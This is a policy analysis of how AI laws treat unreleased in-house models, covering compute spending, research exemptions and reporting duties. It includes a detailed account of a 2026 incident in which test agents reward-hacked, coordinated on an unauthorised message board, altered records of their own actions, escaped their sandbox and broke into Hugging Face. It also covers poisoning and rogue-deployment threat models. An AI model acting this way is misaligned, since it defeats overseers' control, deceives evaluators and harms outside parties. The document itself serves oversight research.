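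Under drug law, a company can study a compound in the laboratory and in animals without applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it must normally apply before giving a new drug to people. The FDA then has 30 days to review the plan and can put the trial on hold. This requirement applies even though the trial is still research and the company may be years away from having a product to sell.

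The FDA's system also addresses two of the objections that remain strong for large AI runs. Companies can amend their trial plans as results come in, so they don't need to foresee everything. And the FDA doesn't disclose that an application exists unless that is already public.

But in-house use of an AI model may not have a starting point as obvious as the first dose in a drug trial. Staff may begin by testing the model, then ask it for help with code, then let it change that code without checking every line. The FDA also reviews risks to people who have agreed to take part, whereas an experiment with an AI model may put outsiders at risk without their knowing it is happening.

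## How much computing goes into unreleased runs, and what do regulators miss as it grows?

A limit on the quantity of exempt research, like the one-tonne limit in EU chemicals law, is easier to set if regulators know roughly how much research there is. No developer publishes a list of the AI models it has trained but not released. The best evidence is what developers spend on computing. Most of their research and development spending goes to something other than the final training runs of the models they release.

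### What developers spend on final runs and on everything else

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as smaller trial runs, synthetic data and basic research.

Epoch AI calculated the $5 billion from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and another $1 billion on research compute, after spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs about 7%. The press figures came from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months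 of the year.

The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the released models, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. The low figures give a cost of about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the total, and the other models were cheaper. It is therefore fairly safe to say that final runs took a minority of the money, but their share could be well above or below a tenth.

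*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
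| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese totals are more reliable than OpenAI's because the companies had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu still had to estimate what the final runs cost, by working out each model's training compute and converting it into dollars. They assumed chips reached 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a range of 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%, so it is unclear which range produced the results.

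MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the research spending on Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its total includes computing services bought from others but not hardware the company owns.

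All these figures are shares of spending rather than of operations. Researchers' chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job, whereas a company keeps the chips in a final run as busy as it can. Suppose chips reach 40% of peak speed in final runs and 20% in everything else. Final runs that took 10% of the money would then have done about 18% of the operations.

The other 90% of OpenAI's money didn't all go into training unreleased models either. Some of it would have bought synthetic data for models that OpenAI later released, and some paid for idle chips. The share spent on training unreleased models is therefore below 90%, but outsiders can't tell how far below.

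Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put OpenAI's projected research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 had probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found better post-training methods, which take many experiments to get right. Total research compute can therefore rise in a year when the run that regulators would count gets smaller.

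OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Research and development used roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If it uses half again in 2026, and final training runs take a tenth of that half, OpenAI will spend $22.5 billion on other research and development. At $140 million per run of 10^26 FLOP, that would pay for about 160 runs. Chip-time prices had risen roughly 30% by May, which would reduce the number to about 125.

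Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Anthropic's IPO prospectus lists $8.95 billion in total compute spending for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. Total compute spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

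Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing between training and research. In the prospectus, it calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Readers can learn the total cost of the work, but not the size of any one run.

### What share of a million chips produces 10^26 FLOP?

Having enough money for 160 large runs isn't evidence that anyone did one, because the money could fund many smaller runs instead. If a developer divided 450,000 H100 chips equally among a thousand month-long experiments, each experiment would use about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Together they would use nearly five times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but each would use less than a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

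A single run crosses a threshold only if the developer gives it enough chips for long enough. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP in thirty days, so reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 96,000 chips.

A developer with a million of these chips therefore needs just under 10% of them for a month to reach 10^26 FLOP, and just under 1% to reach 10^25. The whole fleet would take about three days to reach 10^26 and about seven hours to reach 10^25. If the chips ran at only 20% of peak speed, as they might in an experiment, the shares and times would double.

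Several developers have fleets of about this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. The last column of the table applies the arithmetic above to Epoch's estimates.

| Developer | Fleet at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP in 30 days |
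|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 5.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 8.1% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 9.7% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 15.7% |

These fleets also serve customers. If OpenAI kept half of its chips for research and development, the run would need about 11% of that half. The chips in a run also need fast links between them, so a company can't easily combine spare chips from around the world. But one site may have enough chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's chips on one Amazon campus in Indiana were equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, five times what the run needs.

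The share of OpenAI's fleet needed for such a run has changed over time by more than any of these corrections. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents, and a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied 94% of them. The same run would have occupied 25% of the fleet a year later and 5.5% at the end of 2025 (the figure in the table). Epoch AI's growth estimates suggest that the fleet could roughly quadruple again in 2026, reducing the share to about 1.4%.

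In 2023, a run of this size would have had to be the company's main project, since a company would hardly have used nearly all its chips for a month on a prototype it might shelve. When the same run takes only 1.4% of the fleet, it could be one team's experiment. These estimates show that cost and capacity no longer rule out a research run above 10^26 FLOP, though none of them identifies one that a developer has carried out.

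### What a fixed exemption leaves out as fleets grow

Developers test a design at smaller scales before committing to a final run, and these trials tend to grow with the final runs. Suppose a trial uses a tenth of the final run's compute. A trial for a run of 10^25 FLOP would use 10^24, the same as the seven-hour experiment Run A, which is below every threshold for advanced models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A trial for that run would use 5 × 10^25, five times the amount at which EU law presumes that a released model poses systemic risk.

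The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, final runs would grow from Grok 4's size to 10^27 FLOP in about five months, and a trial for a run that large would also reach the American threshold. But the best models have often come from smaller runs. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. A developer whose final runs stayed in that range would still do its trials below 10^25 FLOP.

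Once a training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP, whether the company must notify the European Commission probably depends on its reasons for the run, which don't matter below that threshold. To learn those reasons, the Commission would have to take the company's word or ask for internal plans, which may have been vague. As more runs cross the threshold, more compute falls under a test that only the company can apply, even if the exemption's wording doesn't change.

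An exempt model can also contribute to a product. Epoch AI raises the measurement question of whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training text. Under the European guidelines, the total includes the compute used to write the text but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company trains a research model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. The company then uses 10^24 FLOP to write text with the model, and 8 × 10^24 to train a product on that text and other data. The product's count is 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, although making both models took more than twenty times that threshold.

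The Commission might object that a model used to generate text for a product is no longer a research model, but it would first have to know that the model exists.

A model can also help develop its successor by writing code or planning experiments, and the guidelines don't count that help. Kwon and Casper describe in-house use as "upstream" of public release because decisions about it affect which products appear later and how soon. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that Claude was taking a very active part in designing the next Claude. If so, regulators who examine only released models miss part of how those models were developed.

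### Models in use before their release

In-house models can be ahead of public ones because staff get them first. Pistillo collects several cases from system cards, which are developers' descriptions of a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. GPT-4's estimated training compute is above today's European threshold and below the American ones.

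The passages that Pistillo quotes about the 2026 cases give no dates or durations. Anthropic wrote that it gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a version that wasn't yet final. GPT-4's six months is therefore the only period Pistillo documents, and it is several years old.

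We also can't infer from a model's availability how much people relied on it. OpenAI's staff may have spent much of the six months testing GPT-4, which is what a regulator would want them to do. The account of Opus 4.6 is more informative because it describes use that spread through the company during training. A duty that began when training ended would not have covered that use.

The delay also gives regulators less warning. Suppose a company trains a model for 58 days, as in Run C, and then uses it in-house for six months. If an authority first hears of the model at release, about eight months will have passed since training began. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be nearly three times as large by then, and the model will be far from the largest. A government could use those eight months to hire specialists or prepare for a new kind of cyberattack.

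Outsiders sometimes see information about models before release. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports on a review that METR carried out at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and see benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with estimates of how its models were progressing. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

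Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid giving others a plan for going faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The review is good evidence that information about unreleased models can change outsiders' view of how fast the field is moving, but the public has it only because Anthropic chose to allow it.

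### Information that a regulator needs before it can ask

A regulator that suspects the law covers an in-house model may be unable to demand the information it needs to confirm this. Kwon and Casper describe the usual order of enforcement, in which an authority establishes that the law covers an activity, demands information about it, checks whether the company complied, and acts on any breach. To establish that the law covers an in-house model, the authority may need to know the training compute, what the model can do and how staff use it. But it can't compel the company to reveal those things until it has established that the law applies.

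Kwon and Casper find that the summaries under state laws, New York's register, and the powers to request a model each provide only part of the information regulators lack. Incident reports also provide only part of it, because an official who has never seen a system working normally may not be able to tell what led up to a failure.

The problem is less severe for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimated their computing fleets from power figures, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres, without any legal powers. An authority could do the same and draw up a short list of companies able to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It could then check whether each company had registered or published the documents the law requires.

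Such estimates are much less useful for finding a particular run. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of OpenAI's fleet spans more than 900,000 chips, nearly ten times the number needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. In 2023, an outsider who knew the fleet's size could have worked out that OpenAI had enough chips for only one such run at a time. By the end of 2025 it had enough for about eighteen, and a single run was far too small to detect from these estimates.

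### Are most large models released soon anyway?

Defenders of the exemption can reply that most experiments are small, and that companies soon release nearly all the large models they train. The first point is almost certainly right. A fleet can support thousands of experiments only if most are far below the thresholds, and a team learns more from many small trials than from a few large ones.

The second point also has some support. Denain and Wu think it likely that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai publicly released their largest models in 2025, or built any private commercial versions by adding a little training to models they had released. The companies also have a strong motive to release their models. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can provide, so it gives up revenue whenever it uses chips to train a model it won't sell.

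This is a good argument against making companies report every experiment. It probably also means that there were few large unreleased models in 2025. But Denain and Wu didn't count the models, and only gave a judgement about three companies in a footnote. The pattern also may not last, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes a smaller share of a developer's chips each year.

Commercial motives can also favour keeping a model unreleased. A very large model is slow and expensive to run for customers. Epoch AI points out that a developer can distil one into a smaller model that is faster and cheaper. A company that did this would have good reason to sell the small model and keep the large one for making more small models. It would also avoid showing competitors its best work.

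A small training run is less reassuring than it used to be. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released less than a year earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A prototype can therefore be among the most capable models in the world without being among those trained with the most compute.

How soon companies release their models matters almost as much as whether they do, because even in six months a company's engineers can use an unreleased model to do a good deal of work on the next one. To find out which models went unreleased and for how long, a regulator would need a list of runs above each threshold, with the date on which the company released or shelved each model. Developers should have most of this information already, because they schedule the chips. No European or American law now in force requires them to hand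 over the full list.

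## What harm can a model do before it is released?

A list of large unreleased models is worth collecting only if those models can hurt people while they are still inside the company. METR's January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argued that they can. Thieves, employees and the model itself can all do damage well before release, but AI companies concentrated their safety tests just before release, which makes sense if the danger comes from customers. Acharya and Delaney made a similar case the same year in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, and judged that the industry's security was probably too weak to stop attackers such as foreign states.

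These works describe four routes to harm: theft of the model, misuse by insiders, faster AI development that outsiders can't see, and unapproved actions by the model. Such unapproved actions led to a break-in at another company in July 2026.

### Theft

A trained model is a set of files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and use it for cyberattacks or to catch up with the company that paid for it. Testing a model before release does little to prevent this, because a test doesn't make the files harder to copy.

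METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a product or tell its staff to stop using an in-house tool, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the model's parameters, even if the model is a shelved prototype like the one from Run B.

An unreleased model may be a more attractive target for theft than a released one. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), also by Delaney and Acharya, argues that a country trying to overtake American companies would need their newest models, and that a thief who waited for the release would get a model that was already months old. By 2025, training a leading model cost close to $1 billion and required chips that the US tries to keep from its rivals, so stealing one could be far more attractive than training one.

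The article uses a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level 1 stops hobbyists, and level 5 would resist the world's best attackers. Google said its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2. Level 5 would cost too much for any single company and would slow research down, so a company competing with others has a reason to delay it.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. AI Frontiers does not report that anyone copied a leading model's parameters in either case, so these incidents are stronger evidence of weak security than of theft.

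An intruder could tamper with a model instead of copying it. In a 2023 experiment that the article cites, researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. If the company used the damaged model to train the next one, the next one could pick up the same fault.

METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves can't target a model they have never heard of.

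### Misuse by insiders

AI companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Researchers find them more useful than versions that refuse. As Kwon and Casper explain, some employees can also rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools, which a customer can't do. Suppose an employee with a grudge asks such a model for help with a cyberattack. The public version would probably refuse, but the employee would get help from the internal version unless someone was monitoring how staff use it.

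Managers can misuse a model too, and they may also control the monitoring. METR argues that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. Kwon and Casper give a milder example, in which a company uses an in-house model to analyse its users' behaviour and emotional responses and keep them on its service longer. That could do a lot of harm without breaking any AI law.

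This is the route with the least evidence behind it. METR's essay gives no actual case, although a well-hidden one wouldn't be public.

### Faster development that outsiders can't see

A company that uses its best model to help develop the next one gets the next one sooner. The new model is also better at research, so the company gains more by keeping it from competitors. If this continues, the gap widens between the models the company uses and the models the public knows about.

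Faster research can cause harm indirectly, by giving governments and security staff less time to prepare and by letting flaws pass from one model to the next before anyone notices. In the most serious version of this worry, as Pistillo summarises it, AI systems that train their successors could set off explosive growth in capabilities, and people could lose the ability to understand or control the result.

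The gap could also be useful. AI Frontiers suggests treating it as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms use an unreleased model to repair software before attackers get a model as good. That works only if the company tells those firms about the model.

How far this has gone is hard to judge, because the companies' own measures are of different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code, as Kwon and Casper report. But the share of code that a model writes isn't the share of time that it saves. If coding takes a share *s* of a project's time and models make it *k* times faster, then

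speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and models make it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.7 times faster, because researchers would still have to decide what to try, wait for chips to finish the experiments and interpret the results. The limit would disappear only if models took over those jobs too.

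OpenAI's measure is closer to research itself. The company set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

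Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, fell short of this threshold, but that models with better supporting software might not be far from it. Newer models are considerably stronger, so that judgement is weak evidence about today's models. As late as May 2026, Pistillo wrote that nobody could fully automate AI research and development.

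Most of these figures come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and outsiders can't check them. METR had inside access to Anthropic for its review, so its finding that the pace had doubled is better evidence. But more chips might explain much of the gain, since Anthropic's spending on research computing had grown about fivefold over a similar period.

### Actions that nobody approved

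Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its reward in ways the developer didn't intend, such as finding the answers to a test instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. To see the most the model can do, a developer may then give it a computer and software tools and test it with fewer safeguards than a product would have. If the model gets past the limits on the test, its actions reach real systems.

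METR warned in its essay that such actions could happen during training, before the model is finished. Acharya and Delaney expected that future models might make unauthorised copies of themselves on company servers, leak their own code, or corrupt the development of later models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked for signs of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. The main conclusion, as given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions with software tools) inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR worded this finding cautiously and called the exercise a pilot.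 The period it assessed ended on 16 March, less than four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on 898 cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials to the company's messaging platform.

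OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could state whether OpenAI had redacted anything important. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer might catch them. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were guarding against.

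An unreleased model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1. It was one of several research models that OpenAI began training with reinforcement learning in May and June and never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available by late August, also took part. They reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

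OpenAI describes the internal model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which could refer to parameters, training compute or both, so outsiders can't tell from this how much compute went into it. The model is very probably above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since GPT-4 was probably already above it in 2023. It is unclear whether the model is also above 10^26 FLOP, so the American laws might not treat it as a frontier model.

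Even if they did, OpenAI may have had no duty under an AI law to report the intrusion. Nobody died or was injured, so California's law wouldn't count it as a loss of control. Its separate category for deception might apply, because the agents altered records of their own actions. But they did so to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI would have had to conclude that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws weren't in effect yet.

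In Europe, the research exemption probably covered the tests on Internal Model 1, which led the attack. The AI Act would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, if OpenAI released it in the EU. OpenAI might therefore have had to send the AI Office a report on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on Internal Model 1.

### Would notice of the run have changed anything?

Reporting the model would probably not have helped much by itself, because OpenAI knew the model existed and still missed the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports one of the missed chances, an alert two weeks before the break-in. The dates below come from Axios, Forlini and OpenAI.

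| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; the security team makes repairs and OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
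| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

A compute notice sent in the spring would have given an authority the size of the model and the dates of its training. An official could then have asked how OpenAI planned to isolate the model during tests, and a good question might have led someone to check. But the notice would have contained nothing about agents sending each other messages. The OpenAI leaders in charge of the response in early July didn't know what the team had seen in May, and an outside official would hardly have known more.

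An incident report could have done more if it had come early enough. A 72-hour deadline from the 27 June alert would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before agents got into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. Either deadline would have helped only if staff had recognised the alert as a reportable incident. They had just decided that it wasn't serious enough to stop a test, so they probably wouldn't have thought it worth reporting to the government.

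As a partial answer, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what led the model to misbehave and how training had produced that tendency. With a log, companies wouldn't have to rely on whoever was on call to judge an alert's importance.

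Officials learn from a compute report that a model exists, roughly how large it is and when it will be ready, but not what it can do, who is using it or whether the tests are safe. An incident report shows what went wrong with one model, but nothing about the company's other models. Officials would need both kinds of report to work out how common incidents are. Ten serious incidents would be alarming if companies had trained a dozen large models that year, but less alarming if they had trained a thousand.

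Neither report explains why a company thinks an in-house model is safe to use. IAPS, which also published Acharya and Delaney's work, proposes a separate risk report for that in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house. Internal Model 1 shows a possible gap in this proposal. OpenAI was still testing the model when it caused the damage, and a company could argue that testing a model doesn't yet count as using it.

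### How serious is the record so far?

A sceptic can fairly say that the system worked without new laws. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the intrusion and gave the outside investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, which METR called an excellent precedent. Four competing companies let METR examine their internal models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported similar cases of agents leaving their test environments to cheat. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI's customers lost no data.

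The disclosure was not entirely voluntary, though, because Hugging Face made the intrusion public before OpenAI knew about its own role. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had taken any of its data. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents also gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. If they had breached only that cluster, no outside victim could have reported it, and the public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to disclose it.

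The outside review's stated scope was also limited to 26 June to 13 July (Forlini gives a narrower window, from 7 July), so it didn't cover the sighting in May or the final week inside OpenAI's network. Forlini adds that OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the recent failures that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He asked for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases, and greater visibility into internal use.

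The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a better argument for the sceptic, because it suggests that the test conditions mattered more than whether the model was on sale. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and let agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers. It had also set 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved and that may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A rule that covered only unreleased models would miss a released model running under the same conditions. But only the developer can easily create those conditions, so the evidence also counts against the idea that the danger begins at release.

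No mass harm followed. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and at least one of them would probably have been much worse if most in-house models were close to causing a disaster. But OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion as a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

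The good record is also less reassuring for harms that are harder to detect. Agents that break into a company leave traces and a victim with reason to complain. But a thief may copy a model without leaving traces or the owner noticing, and a company whose research is speeding up in private has no incident to report.

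## How could large internal runs be covered, and how would reports be checked?

To learn about large in-house models in time, a government needs a reporting duty that applies before anything goes wrong. Lawmakers could tie this duty to the size of a training run, to the company, or to the work a model does for the company's staff. They could also require a company to pause at certain points until it has shown that it can continue safely.

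### Notice of a large run

The simplest design requires a company to tell an authority when it plans or starts a run above a set number of operations, whatever the run is for. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal worked this way. The company reports the size and dates of the run and a few facts about how it will handle the model. The paperwork costs the company very little compared with the run, and the authority pays for a small staff who can read the notices.

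*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes compute as fairly easy to define, measure and verify.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect training compute to become harder to define. They ask whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy. If it does, a run planned at 9 × 10^25 operations that has to repeat 15% of its work would end at about 1.04 × 10^26. If it doesn't, the run would stay below the American threshold. They also ask what to count if a model keeps learning while people use it, and whether a small model should count as large if a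 large model discovered its design. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but states might give different answers, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

A company can also get more capability from the operations that count toward the threshold. Ansari lists four methods that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. Some of these wouldn't work in the EU, where the count includes the compute behind reused parameters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, in two and a half years developers could do with 10^25 operations what takes 10^26 today, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not cover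 those runs.

### A research exemption with an upper limit

A law could keep its research exemption but end it at a set amount of compute, much as EU chemicals law limits exempt experiments to one tonne a year. A company could call a run below the limit research and report nothing, but it would have to report any run above the limit, whatever its purpose.

The duties that apply once the exemption ends determine what the company has to report and how much that costs. If the EU ended its exemption at 10^25 FLOP and applied all its duties for released models, the team behind Run B would have to evaluate and document a prototype that it was about to shelve. That could cost far more than a short research notice and would protect hardly anyone, so the notice would make more sense for such a model.

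Limiting the research exemption might not bring a shelved prototype under the EU AI Act, because the Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market. Lawmakers would also have to add a new triggering event, such as the start of training. California would need one too, and it has no general research exemption to limit.

### Duties that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use developers' spending, instead of compute, to decide which ones a law covers. The law would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development or on computing, which they expect would cover five to ten firms in the United States.

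Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before it answered. This new training method greatly improved performance in mathematics and coding, when many people had expected the next leading model to use far more training compute than GPT-4. The much smaller o1-mini also outperformed many leading models in these subjects. A threshold of 10^26 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, but a spending test would have covered OpenAI.

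A covered company would report on its procedures and activities as a whole. These could include how it protects its research secrets and how it watches for sabotage by staff, which have little to do with the size of any one model. The cost would fall on a few rich companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose particular duties, and they accept that some duties could still depend on a model's properties. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote.)

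Coverage depends heavily on how lawmakers write the test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act, calls its requirement of both high revenue and high spending a loophole because it leaves out research companies with no revenue yet. He would cover any company that meets either test. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, based on a framework that also requires only one of the two. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion.

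Even a test based on spending alone would miss some companies. Run C uses $280 million of chip time, so a laboratory could complete it, pay its staff and do its other experiments for less than $1 billion in a year. A company that finds a cheaper training method is also less likely to be covered, although its models may be just as capable.

The other weakness is that officials learn who the large developers are but not what they have trained. A company could describe excellent procedures without mentioning Run C. The law would also have to require a list of models, and it would need a rule limiting which models belong on the list to keep it short. That rule could be based on compute even if compute no longer decided which companies the law covered.

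### Duties that follow the model's work

A functional test depends on what staff use a model to do. It could start from the idea of "privileged tasks" in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), meaning work that materially shapes a developer's research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, writing training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the systems the company uses to build and run its models.

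Under a law based on this list, the company would report when it gave a model such a task, what systems the model could reach and what safeguards applied. Such a law would cover the earlier unreleased research model that writes training text for a product just under the European threshold, because writing training data is a privileged task whatever the size of the product.

The company has to track what its staff do with each model. This could take considerable work, because nearly every model at an AI company will do something on the list. If an engineer asks a small model to fix one line in a program that tests another model, the small model has helped to evaluate the other one. A workable law would have to set how much of a task a model must do, or how freely it must act, before the duty starts. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, similarly want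 governments to specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, as preparation for a possible slowdown. Doing this well will take time.

A functional test also does not cover a model that is not in use, such as the shelved prototype from Run B, even though a thief could still copy it.

### Assessment before staff use

A law could also forbid a company from using a large model for ordinary work until the company or an outside party has assessed the risks. OpenAI already does something similar voluntarily. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, practical use by employees, and release to others, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

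The law would require the company to report the result of the assessment. The main drawback is delay. If the company behind Run C had to wait a month, its engineers would use an older model during that month while one that took $280 million of chip time sat unused.

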